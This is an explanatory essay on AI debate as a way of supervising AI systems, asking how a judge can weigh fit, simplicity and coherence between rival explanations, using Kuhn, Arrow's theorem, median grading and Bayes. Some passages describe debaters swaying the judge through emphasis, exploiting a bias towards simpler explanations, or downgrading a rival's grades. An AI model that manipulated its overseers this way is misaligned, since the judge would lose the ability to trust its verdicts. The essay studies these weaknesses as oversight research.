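# How a judge can weigh explanatory virtues when AI debaters defend rival explanations of the same evidence

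## AI debate, inference to the best explanation and the explanatory virtues

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. In many debates, the debaters disagree about a fact, and the judge can look for evidence that settles it. In others, they accept the same facts and disagree only about what explains them.

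In an invented case, a family comes home after a week away to find the mains-powered kitchen clock five hours slow, ice cream that has softened and frozen again, and a six-hour gap in the burglar alarm's log. One debater argues that the power failed once while they were out. The other argues for three unrelated faults: a sticking clock, a bad freezer thermostat and an alarm that stopped recording. Neither disputes the observations. The power cut is the simpler explanation, but a six-hour cut should have left the clock six hours slow, not five. Three separate faults fit every figure exactly, because each could have lasted any length of time, but the judge would have to accept that all three happened in the same week by coincidence.

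So the judge has to decide whether one missing hour matters more than two extra faults. Suppose the judge picks the power cut after its defender dwells on the coincidence. Someone then reruns the debate with the same facts and explanations, but this time the other debater spends every turn on the missing hour, and the judge picks the three faults. This judge is registering emphasis, because the verdict follows whichever virtue a debater stresses. To score the trade-off, the judge would have to use weights that they can state and defend, and that stay the same whichever debater defends each explanation. A judge who always favours the simpler story is consistent, but is not scoring the trade-off without a reason for that preference. Whether judges can score such trade-offs is an open question, and the answer limits which disputes people can rely on debate to settle.

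### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. Because the game is zero-sum, training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. The paper proposes training through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against a copy of itself.

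Debaters in the original proposal choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the truth and the other a falsehood, because a win for the honest side then shows that honesty is the better strategy. Their first judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Later experimenters have usually compared debate with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to the judge's questions.

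The hope behind debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater can press a liar for details until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to seven, so she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure. Alice splits that range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second figure. She then claims that one of those two primes is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to name 15, and the judge can check that 15 is divisible by three and so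 isn't prime.

Four splits are enough for sixteen numbers, and about thirty for a billion. The judge sees only the one path through the count that the debaters disputed. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. A judge who just checks a single proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

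### Where the checking stops

The judge can resolve much of the dispute about the house in the same way, by checking smaller claims. To test whether a power cut explains all three observations, the judge can find out whether the clock, the freezer and the alarm all run on the mains. The judge can check the missing hour by subtraction, and can even check which explanation is simpler once the debaters agree to count separate events. But if the debaters disagree about whether simplicity matters more than fit in this case, there may be no smaller claim for the judge to check.

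A debater can give checkable reasons for the weight a virtue should get. For example, repair records might show how often alarms fail, or similar cases might show how often the coincidence turned out to be real. But if the debaters still disagree after giving all their reasons, the judge has to supply the weight, and a debater's choice of emphasis can then decide the outcome.

Irving and colleagues noted a version of this problem, which is that debate explores one line of evidence while many judgements require people to combine several. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but they were unsure about other cases. They also considered a debate about whether to go on holiday to Alaska or Bali, in which a debater might argue that the two places are too dissimilar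 to compare. They thought judges should reward an admission of ignorance if the debater can justify it. This is a reasonable option for a judge who has no weights, but it cannot be routine, because debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have encountered the same limit in AI safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider splitting the question of whether a new AI system is safe into smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods, including debate, assume that a single person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly, but experts are likely to disagree about this one. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the question is worthwhile as long as each piece is easier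 to judge than the whole. That seems right for claims about an explanation's scope or fit, but doubtful for the weight a virtue should get, because "how much should simplicity count in this case?" looks about as hard to answer as the original dispute. An earlier UK AISI sketch of how debate might support a safety argument raises a related worry that people may know some truths only through intuition acquired from many examples, which a debater could not lay out as a chain of deductions.

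There is little evidence on how judges handle rival explanations, partly because debate experiments mostly use questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that they do so because, without a known answer, a change of mind may not be an improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on mathematics, warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when no objective answer exists.

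### Inference to the best explanation

Both debaters in the case of the house want the judge to make an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Gilbert Harman seems to have coined the phrase in 1965. In an example from Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), an astronomer concludes that a star is moving away because its motion would explain the reddening of its light. Cabrera's survey, also titled *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes a standard form of the argument from the philosopher William Lycan: certain facts need explaining; hypothesis H explains them; no available competitor explains them as well; therefore H is true. Some philosophers write "probably true" instead, because the conclusion can be false even when all the premises hold.

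What makes one explanation better than another is its explanatory virtues. Philosophers and psychologists have named a great many. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, sorts 22 of them into five families. Most discussions of trade-offs, though, start from the five that Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, picked out as the usual marks of a good scientific theory:

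- Fit is how closely an explanation agrees with the evidence in hand; Kuhn's word is accuracy. A six-hour power cut implies a clock six hours slow, so a clock five hours slow is a near miss.
- Scope is how wide a range of facts an explanation covers. Darwin's natural selection accounts for the similar bones in a human hand and a bat's wing, and also for the useless teeth of unborn calves.
- Simplicity is how little an explanation assumes. One power cut assumes less than three faults.
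- Fruitfulness is how far an explanation leads to new findings. Two astronomers explained the odd orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and the search for it turned up Neptune.
- Coherence is the agreement of an explanation's parts with each other and with accepted knowledge; Kuhn's word is consistency. Einstein's proposal of 1905 that light comes in particles did badly here, because physicists already accepted that light is a wave.

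A theory can be simple in one way and not in another. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, distinguishes the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles from the number of kinds of thing it says exist. The virtues also trade off against each other in successful science. In one of Mohammadian's examples, physicists who posited the Higgs boson gave up some simplicity by adding a new fundamental particle, but their theory could then explain more.

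Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the one most probably true, from the "loveliest", which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely. To say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton held that inference to the best explanation is interesting only if "best" means loveliest, because telling scientists to infer the likeliest hypothesis doesn't tell them how to identify it. His substantive claim was that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. A debater who praises an explanation for its simplicity or scope is appealing to its loveliness, but the judge wants to know which explanation is true, so such a debate is worth holding only if loveliness is some guide to truth.

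### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation (also called abduction), objected in 1989 that it selects only from the explanations people have thought of. If the true one is not among them, the winner is merely "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven, van Fraassen and colleagues, 1997) argues that getting from "best of these" to "true" requires a further premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives this premise as the claim that the best of all possible explanations is usually among those considered. Van Fraassen saw no reason to think humans are so privileged.

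Requiring the winning explanation to be good in its own right, as well as better than its rivals, does not solve the problem. Lipton added a condition of this sort, but Davey gives a counterexample in *There Are No Bad Lots*. Someone wakes to a filthy kitchen and immediately blames a flatmate they are on bad terms with, without considering that the other flatmate might have done it. The accusation is plausible and has no competitor in the accuser's mind, so it meets both requirements, yet the evidence does not support it. Another possible fix is to add "none of the above" to the list of explanations. This guarantees that something on the list is true, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the extra item makes no definite predictions, so nobody can rank it as an explanation.

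Two replies are stronger. Cabrera argues that background knowledge rules out most conceivable explanations before anyone starts comparing them, and that every method of scientific inference depends on such knowledge, so a critic who distrusts it must object to all those methods. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires diligence. The reasoner must have good grounds for thinking the explanation is the best of all those easily available, including ones they would have thought of when calmer or after asking a friend. Davey accepts that, as a result, people may draw such inferences only fairly late in an inquiry.

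When debaters choose their own answers, competition gives each of them some motive to search for good explanations. If Alice opens with a weak explanation, Bob can win by offering a stronger one. But debaters can only offer explanations they think of, and two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues give shared weights and training data as reasons to expect correlated mistakes from AIs that do research. A debater also gains by finding the explanation the judge will like best, which may not be the true one.

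When someone else assigns the two answers, the debaters have little motive to search for others. An intruder who switched off the electricity to silence the alarm would be a third explanation of the state of the house, and the family would want to hear it, but neither debater wins by raising it. A judge who must pick one of the two also cannot apply Lipton's condition and say that neither is good enough, unless the rules allow it. The verdict then supports only the claim that one explanation is better than the other, and whoever set the question is responsible for the list of candidates. If both assigned answers are false, a judge could weigh simplicity against fit impeccably and still endorse a falsehood.

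### Whether the virtues point to truth

Few people doubt that fit is evidence, but the other virtues are more controversial. Van Fraassen classed simplicity and scope as pragmatic, which Zukerman summarizes as reasons to prefer a theory "independently of questions of truth". He also argued that a theory that explains more must contain more claims, and so has more ways of being false: P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). For example, "the power failed because a tree brought down the line" explains more than "the power failed", but it cannot be more probable.

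The inequality is beyond dispute, but it applies only where one theory contains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which relied on an invisible medium called the ether. The two make the same predictions, and physicists regard Einstein's as the better explanation, yet it is quite unclear in what sense Einstein's theory has more ways of being false. Rival answers in a debate also normally exclude each other, so neither can contain the other, and van Fraassen's argument leaves open which is more probable.

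That answers one argument against the virtues but gives no reason to trust them. Lipton himself asked why we should suppose that "ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds". He answered that the success of any other method is just as mysterious because, as David Hume argued, nobody can justify reasoning from past cases to new ones without assuming what they set out to prove. This is a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it does little to help a judge who trusts ordinary evidence and wants to know whether simplicity deserves the same trust.

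William Roche and Elliott Sober argue that being explanatory is not itself evidence. Suppose figures show that 60% of heavy smokers in some group have lung cancer, so that the probability that Smith, a heavy smoker, has cancer is 0.6. Adding the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer leaves that probability at 0.6, even though the hypothesis would explain the figures. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* accepts the calculation but disputes the conclusion. It argues that some virtues can help to justify believing a hypothesis without making it any more probable, much as a suspect's motive may justify an accusation that a statistic about people like him would not, even if both made his guilt equally probable. If that is right, the judge's instructions matter, because a judge could properly answer "Which explanation is more probable?" and "Which explanation should we accept?" differently after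 the same debate.

The remaining evidence concerns track records and is mixed. The discovery of Neptune supports trusting explanatory virtues. But physicists largely rejected Einstein's particles of light for about twenty years because they clashed with the wave theory, which is a reason not to trust coherence too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports psychological studies of ordinary reasoners, with results on both sides. Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. Igor Douven found in 2016 that participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. Lombrozo's finding is more worrying for debate, because a debater with the simpler explanation could win by exploiting the bias.

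Even a judge convinced that all five virtues are evidence of truth would not know how strong each one is as evidence. In the house example, the judge would still have to weigh the missing hour against the coincidence. Kuhn, who drew up the list of virtues, thought that scientists who share it can reasonably weigh its items differently.

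## Ptolemy against Copernicus: shared criteria, different weights

Kuhn's best-known example is the choice an astronomer faced around 1600 between two accounts of the heavens. In Ptolemy's, which dated from antiquity, the earth stands still, and the sun, moon and planets travel around it on combinations of circles. In the one Copernicus published in 1543, the earth is a planet, and all the planets orbit the sun. Both had to explain the same observations, including retrograde motion. A planet such as Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but now and then it appears to stop, go backwards for a while and then resume its usual direction.

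### The two systems, virtue by virtue

The two systems fit the observations about equally well. Kuhn points out that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, says Copernicus's system fit slightly better because he worked from more recent observations, but thinks a follower of Ptolemy could have matched it by adjusting the circles. An astronomer who cared only about fit therefore had no good reason to switch, and if nobody had found other reasons, Kepler would never have made his improvements.

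Ptolemy's system did better on coherence. Neither system contradicted itself, but only Ptolemy's fit the physics of the time, which depended on a stationary earth and explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly. If the earth was moving, that physics was wrong, and Copernicus had no replacement for it.

Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense but not in another. Working out where Mars would be on a given night took about as much calculation with either system. But to explain the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes go backwards, Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, while Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn says this kind of simplicity was vitally important to Kepler and Galileo. It was not the most natural kind for professional astronomers, whose job was to calculate positions.

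Norton explains why Copernicus could do without the extra circles. We watch the planets from an earth that circles the sun once a year, so they all seem to wobble in time with the earth's motion. Copernicus could therefore trace all the wobbles to a single cause, while Ptolemy had to give each planet its own extra motion and treat the coordination between them as a coincidence. The three faults in the house had the same weakness, since they fitted every observation but only by coincidence. Copernicus compared the older system to a body put together from the hands, feet and head of different people, "a monster rather than a man".

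### Two difficulties with shared criteria

Kuhn uses the case to illustrate two difficulties. The criteria are imprecise, so astronomers who both want a simple theory can disagree about which system is simpler. The criteria also conflict, so astronomers who agree that Copernicus's system is simpler and Ptolemy's more coherent can still disagree about which to accept.

Even fit, which Kuhn considered the most nearly decisive criterion, can favor one theory in one area and its rival in another. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether burning materials combine with oxygen or give off a substance called phlogiston. Everyone agreed that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which defenders of phlogiston had hardly tried to explain. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do.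 To choose on fit alone, a chemist had to decide which area mattered more, and Kuhn held that chemists could differ about this without breaking any rule of good science. So a judge told to consider only fit would still have to decide how much weight to give each area of evidence.

In an earlier book, Kuhn had written that scientists' choices between fundamental theories "cannot be resolved by proof", and that discussing how scientists make them means discussing "techniques of persuasion". Critics took him to mean that scientific debates are "mere persuasive displays without deliberative substance". Kuhn called this a total misunderstanding. He thought that scientists have good reasons for their choices, but that no single way of combining those reasons binds everyone. One astronomer may give more weight to simplicity and another to coherence without either being irrational.

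Kuhn's view allows scoring, as long as each astronomer sticks to their own weights. But two judges who did this could reach opposite verdicts on the same debate, and Kuhn would not say that either had made a mistake. The result would then depend on who was judging.

### Does anyone get to choose the weights?

Kuhn came to call his criteria "values", and Norton thinks this word caused a lot of confusion. People usually pursue values for their own sake, whereas scientists want a simple theory because they hope simplicity will lead them towards the truth. People are also free to choose different values and agree to differ, but choosing a criterion doesn't make it reliable. If a community chose to predict the future from animal entrails, for example, its predictions would still fail.

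Norton thinks some of the criteria are easy to justify. Consistency is one, because a theory that contradicts itself must be false somewhere. Simplicity is harder to justify, and he argues that it works only as a stand-in for background facts about a particular subject. Simpler theories are not more likely to be true as a general rule, but facts about planets or diseases may make a simpler explanation more likely in those subjects.

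If Norton is right, a disagreement about how much simplicity should count would be a disagreement about facts, so at least one debater would be wrong, and the judge could ask both for evidence. But the evidence may not be available when the judge needs it. In 1600, the relevant background facts included whether the accepted physics was correct, which was part of the astronomers' dispute.

### Criteria as voters

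For Kuhn, there are many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no way to single out the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the more worrying possibility that there are none at all. He borrowed a result from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst. Any method of choosing a theory is then like a voting rule, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proposed four conditions that a reasonable voting rule should meet. Applied to theories, they are:

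- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking however the theories rank on each criterion.
- **Weak Pareto:** a theory that beats another on every criterion also beats it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on how either compares with a third.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion is so important that the theory that does better on it always wins, whatever the other criteria show.

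Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent ranking. Majority rule shows how things can go wrong. Suppose a judge is comparing three explanations on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

A beats B on fit and scope, B beats C on fit and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. The majority verdicts form a cycle, so there is no best explanation. If the judge compares two explanations at a time and eliminates the loser, whoever sets the order chooses the winner. Starting with A and B lets C win, because A beats B and then loses to C, while starting with B and C lets A win, because B beats C and then loses to A.

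This cannot happen with only two explanations. Majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions, and Okasha notes that Kuhn's examples tend to have just two theories. Debates between two AI systems usually have two answers as well. But majority rule counts every criterion equally, so the result depends on how the judge divides up the criteria. If the criteria are fit, coherence and simplicity, Ptolemy and Copernicus tie on fit and win one each of the other two, so the vote is 1–1.

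Okasha suggests splitting an ambiguous criterion. Simplicity could become two criteria, economy of mathematics and ease of calculation. This split makes no difference, because the two systems are equally easy to calculate with. But suppose Copernicus's defender persuades the judge to list "fewer circles" and "fewer coincidences" separately. Copernicus now wins 2–1 without any new evidence about the planets. Ptolemy's defender could respond by splitting coherence into agreement with the physics of falling stones and agreement with the physics of clouds. Okasha accepts that splitting a criterion makes the problem of weights worse. A judge therefore needs to fix the list of criteria before the debate starts.

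Many real questions also have more than two possible answers. In Okasha's example, two things are correlated, and the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Astronomers had a third option in Tycho Brahe's proposal that the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when a debate is limited to two answers, but that limit makes it more likely that the true answer is missing, which is van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot.

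### Ways round the theorem

One way out is to drop the ban on dictators and let fit decide, using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha sees two problems with this. Real data contain errors, so the theory that fits them most closely may be fitting the errors. Someone also has to decide which criterion to use first in a tie. In 1600 the two systems were level on fit, so that decision would have determined the choice between them. Ptolemy wins if coherence comes next, and Copernicus wins if simplicity does.

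Okasha's preferred way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that Arrow's rules use very little information. A ranking shows that one theory is simpler than another, but not how much simpler, or how a gain in simplicity compares with a loss of fit. Sen showed that measuring each voter's preferences more finely is not enough without some comparison between voters or, in this case, between criteria. It would be enough, for example, if scientists could measure scope and accuracy well enough to say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate. Okasha gives probability theory and the statistical criteria for choosing between models as examples of methods that allow such comparisons. He concedes that many different rules may then satisfy Arrow's other conditions, which leads back to Kuhn's problem of having too many.

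Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists often have this much information. Statisticians can count the adjustable numbers in a model and call the model with fewer simpler. But when biologists in the 1940s were debating whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had adjustable numbers to count. Fruitfulness is even harder to measure. It makes sense to say that the oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but not that the difference was greater than the one between Aristotle's theory of motion and Nicole Oresme's medieval one. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* also argues that escaping the theorem in this way requires implausibly fine distinctions between amounts of a virtue.

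Okasha (2015) replies in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that he has little real disagreement with Stegenga, because he had claimed only that the escape sometimes works. But Stegenga's doubts seem well founded for most debates between rival explanations. A debater can often show that an explanation is simpler, but can rarely show by how much, let alone how much lost accuracy the added simplicity makes up for.

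Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, instead rejects the condition that a rule must handle every possible set of rankings. Simplicity depends only on the theories themselves, so new data can change which theory fits best but not which is simpler. Copernicus's system needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's whatever astronomers observe, so a rule does not have to handle cases in which it needs more. With seven theories and two criteria, Arrow's condition covers more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 of these can occur in a small model of science that Morreau constructs.

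Okasha accepted the point about simplicity but noted that theorems like Arrow's can still hold with far fewer combinations. He reported a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one of them fixed, with no ties. Acceptable rules exist in that case, but for any three theories, a single criterion always decides the order of at least one pair. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* cites later work by James Nguyen (2019), according to which the restriction Morreau identified avoids the impossibility.

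Morreau proved a different limit that may matter more for debate. He calls a rule neutral if it treats all theories alike, giving matching verdicts on any two pairs of theories that compare in the same way on every criterion. He showed that if the theories are varied enough, no neutral rule that uses only rankings can meet the Pareto condition without making one criterion a dictator. This limit need not trouble a judge with a single dispute to settle, but an organisation that wanted one scoring rule for hundreds of debates would want that rule to be neutral. Morreau thinks it could reasonably use different rules for ecology and physics, but he regards neutrality within one field as part of a principled method. He leaves open whether real sciences have enough variety for the theorem to apply.

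### Grades instead of rankings

Several philosophers have suggested asking for grades. An astronomer would not just rank Copernicus above Ptolemy for simplicity, but would call one Very Good and the other Fair. If the same grades apply to every criterion, the astronomer can compare a strength on one with a weakness on another. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, imagines the grades an astronomer might have given around 1600:

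| System | Fit | Coherence | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

If a judge turns the grades into points and adds them up, the result can depend on the points chosen. If Very Good, Good, Fair and Bad are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, each system scores 8. If Bad is worth 0 instead, Ptolemy wins 8–7. If Bad stays at 1 but Very Good is worth 5, Copernicus wins 9–8. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose a rule of this kind and show that it meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Boyer-Kassem objects that such numbers have no justification, because the grades only have an order.

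He recommends Majority Judgment, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. It uses the median, which is the middle grade when the grades are in order. Ptolemy's grades are Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good, Good and Bad, so both have a median of Good. To break the tie, the astronomer looks at the grades on either side of the median. A system wins if these are higher or, failing that, if they are closer together, which indicates more agreement between the criteria. Ptolemy wins because his are Good and Fair, one step apart, while Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad, three steps apart.

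Now suppose the astronomer gives simplicity double weight by entering each simplicity grade twice. Ptolemy's grades are then Good, Good, Fair and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good, Very Good, Good and Bad. The middle two grades are Good and Fair for Ptolemy but Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

Copernicus would also win if simplicity had much less than double weight. If simplicity counts three times and the other criteria count twice each, Ptolemy has four Goods and three Fairs, while Copernicus has three Very Goods, two Goods and two Bads. Both medians are still Good, but the grades on either side of the median are Good and Fair for Ptolemy and Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins again. Any extra weight on simplicity reverses the verdict. The method shows exactly how the verdict depends on the weights, but the astronomer still has to choose them.

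### Exaggerated grades

Boyer-Kassem prefers the median partly because it limits the damage from a mistaken or exaggerated grade. Suppose the criteria again have equal weights, and Copernicus's defender persuades the judge to raise the system's simplicity from Very Good to Excellent. In Boyer-Kassem's illustration of a points system, Excellent is worth 10 points and Very Good 7, so Copernicus would gain three points, which could easily change the result. Under the median rule, Copernicus gains nothing. The middle grade is still Good, and the grades on either side are even further apart.

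The principle behind this is that when the losing theory does better on a criterion, more extreme grades on that criterion should not raise the loser's overall grade or lower the winner's. Boyer-Kassem adapts two theorems of Balinski and Laraki. They show that no rule can satisfy this principle for every pair of theories while also meeting his eight other conditions, but that the median rule is the only rule that meets those eight and satisfies the principle for polarized pairs, where the higher one theory's grade on a criterion, the lower the other's.

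This protects the overall grade but not the tie-break, and the astronomers' case goes to a tie-break. Suppose Copernicus's defender leaves the simplicity of Copernicus's system at Very Good but persuades the judge to grade the simplicity of Ptolemy's as Bad instead of Fair. Ptolemy's grades become Good, Good and Bad. Both medians are still Good, but the grades on either side of the median are Good and Bad for Ptolemy and Very Good and Bad for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins. In a close debate under this rule, a debater could gain more by disparaging the rival explanation than by overpraising their own. A judge could guard against this by writing down what counts as Fair and as Bad before hearing any arguments.

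Boyer-Kassem also considers letting people decline to rank two theories that excel on different criteria. He thinks this makes sense for decisions about what to teach or fund, because a university can teach both theories and a funder can split the money. It makes less sense for a scientist deciding which theory to work on. In a debate, a judge advising on which explanation to investigate could reasonably say "both", but a judge whose verdict determines which debater is rewarded in training normally has to pick one.

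### Combining several judges

With a panel, there is a further choice to make. Each judge could combine the criteria into an overall grade for each explanation, and the panel could then take the median of those grades. Or the panel could first agree a median grade for each criterion and then combine the criteria. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which the two procedures produce opposite results. Here are its grades, with the names of three virtues added to make it easier to follow:

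| Explanation and judge | Fit | Coherence | Simplicity | Judge's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, judge 1 | Good | Good | Fair | **Good** |
| A, judge 2 | Good | Fair | Good | **Good** |
| A, judge 3 | Fair | Fair | Fair | **Fair** |
| *A, panel's median* | Good | Fair | Fair | |
| B, judge 1 | Good | Good | Fair | **Good** |
| B, judge 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | **Fair** |
| B, judge 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | **Fair** |
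| *B, panel's median* | Good | Good | Fair | |

If each judge reaches an overall grade first, A wins, because two of the three judges give it a Good and only one gives B a Good. If the panel settles each criterion first, B wins, because it is Good on both fit and coherence, while A is Good only on fit. A and B each have four Goods and five Fairs in total, so the two procedures disagree only because the grades are arranged differently.

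Boyer-Kassem recommends, at least as a default, letting each judge reach an overall grade first. This works even if the judges use different criteria or understand them differently, but the panel cannot then explain its verdict by pointing to a shared view of each criterion. Settling the criteria first makes that explanation possible, but only if everyone uses the same definitions, as grant reviewers usually have to. That would suit a debate whose organisers want the panel to give reasons that others can check. In either case, the organisers should choose the procedure before they see the grades.

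### What scientists write, and how they come to agree

A judge looking for defensible weights might look at scientists' own practice. In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched a large archive of publications in nine subjects for words such as "simple", "accurate" and "consistent" within ten words of "theory", "model" or "hypothesis". Such pairings were fairly uncommon. Even the most frequently mentioned virtue appeared in fewer than 30% of the publications that discussed models, 20% of those that discussed theories and 15% of those that discussed hypotheses.

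The virtue mentioned most often varied with the subject. In physics publications that discussed theories, it was simplicity (19%), and in psychology it was consistency (6%). It also varied with what was being discussed. Astronomers mentioned accuracy more often than simplicity when writing about models (23% against 18%), but simplicity more often when writing about theories. This weakly supports the idea that fields weigh the virtues differently.

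This support is weak because word counts are a poor guide to weights. Scientists may rely on a virtue without naming it. The searches can also pick up the wrong virtue. For example, an author who writes that some results are "consistent with the hypothesis" is describing fit, but the search would count the phrase as consistency. Asking scientists directly how they choose avoids some of these problems. But even a perfect survey would only describe the weights scientists use, and if Norton is right, a judge also needs to know whether those weights lead to the truth.

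If scientists weigh the same criteria differently, we need to explain how they come to agree. Kuhn thought their differences were useful at first, because a community spreads its risks when its members pursue different theories. Some of his followers add that arguments for one theory eventually build up until everyone chooses it, whatever their weights. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that this explanation is incomplete, because scientists who disagree about the weights today may still disagree when more evidence comes in, and a theory may gain more arguments simply because more people are working on it.

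The paper's own explanation is that scientists converge when one theory is better than its rivals on every virtue. An astronomer who cares most about simplicity and one who cares most about coherence will then choose the same theory for different reasons. Its examples include Newton's physics over Descartes's and Darwin's theory of evolution over creationism. The paper considers the objection that this is just Arrow's Pareto condition, which is trivially true. It replies that the voters in Okasha's account are criteria, so his account does not represent individual scientists' differing preferences.

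That seems a fair reply, and it suggests that a judge could first check whether one explanation is at least as good as its rival on every virtue and better on some. If it is, the judge can choose it without deciding how much each virtue should count. Copernicus's system did not pass this test in 1600, because it conflicted with accepted physics. That conflict ended only when Newton explained motion on earth and in the heavens with the same laws, almost a century and a half after Copernicus published. Because new physics removed the conflict, astronomers did not have to agree on how much it should count. A judge who has to decide sooner could ask each debater what new evidence would remove the conflict in their own case, and whether anyone can get it before the verdict.

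## One disease or two: when the trade-off can be calculated

A doctor sees a patient with a rash and a swollen knee. A rare disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 always causes both symptoms. Two common diseases each affect 1 person in 20, and one always causes the rash while the other always causes the swelling. Nothing else causes either symptom, and having one of the common diseases doesn't change the chance of having the other. One debater argues that the patient has the rare disease because that is the simpler explanation, and the other argues that the patient has both common ones.

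Here the doctor can calculate how much simplicity should count, which Kuhn would have left to each doctor's judgment. In a town of 40,000 people, 40 have the rare disease. Another 2,000 have the disease that causes the rash, and 1 in 20 of those, or 100 people, also have the one that causes the swelling. So a patient with both symptoms is 2.5 times as likely to have the two common diseases as the rare one.

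This calculation accounts for simplicity. Requiring a second disease cut the number of people from 2,000 to 100, a 20-fold penalty. But the rare disease is 50 times rarer than either of the common ones, so the two-disease explanation is still more probable. If the common diseases affected 1 person in 50 each, only 16 people in the town would have both, and the simpler explanation would be 2.5 times as probable as its rival. The two explanations are equally probable when each common disease affects about 1 person in 32.

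So when base rates are known, they determine how much weight simplicity should get. This supports Norton's view that simplicity stands in for background facts about a subject. It also helps the judge resist a debater who keeps repeating how unlikely it is to catch two diseases at once, because the factor of 20 already accounts for that.

The debaters can still argue about the assumptions. If 1 in 5 people with the first common disease also had the second, 400 people in the town would have both, ten times as many as have the rare disease. The judge can check the 1-in-5 figure against medical records.

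### Fit and simplicity on one scale

Bayes' rule extends the calculation to explanations that differ in fit. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation before the evidence, divided by that of the other. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. For the patient, the prior odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the two common diseases. The Bayes factor is 1, because the symptoms are certain under either explanation, so multiplying by it leaves the odds at 2.5 to 1.

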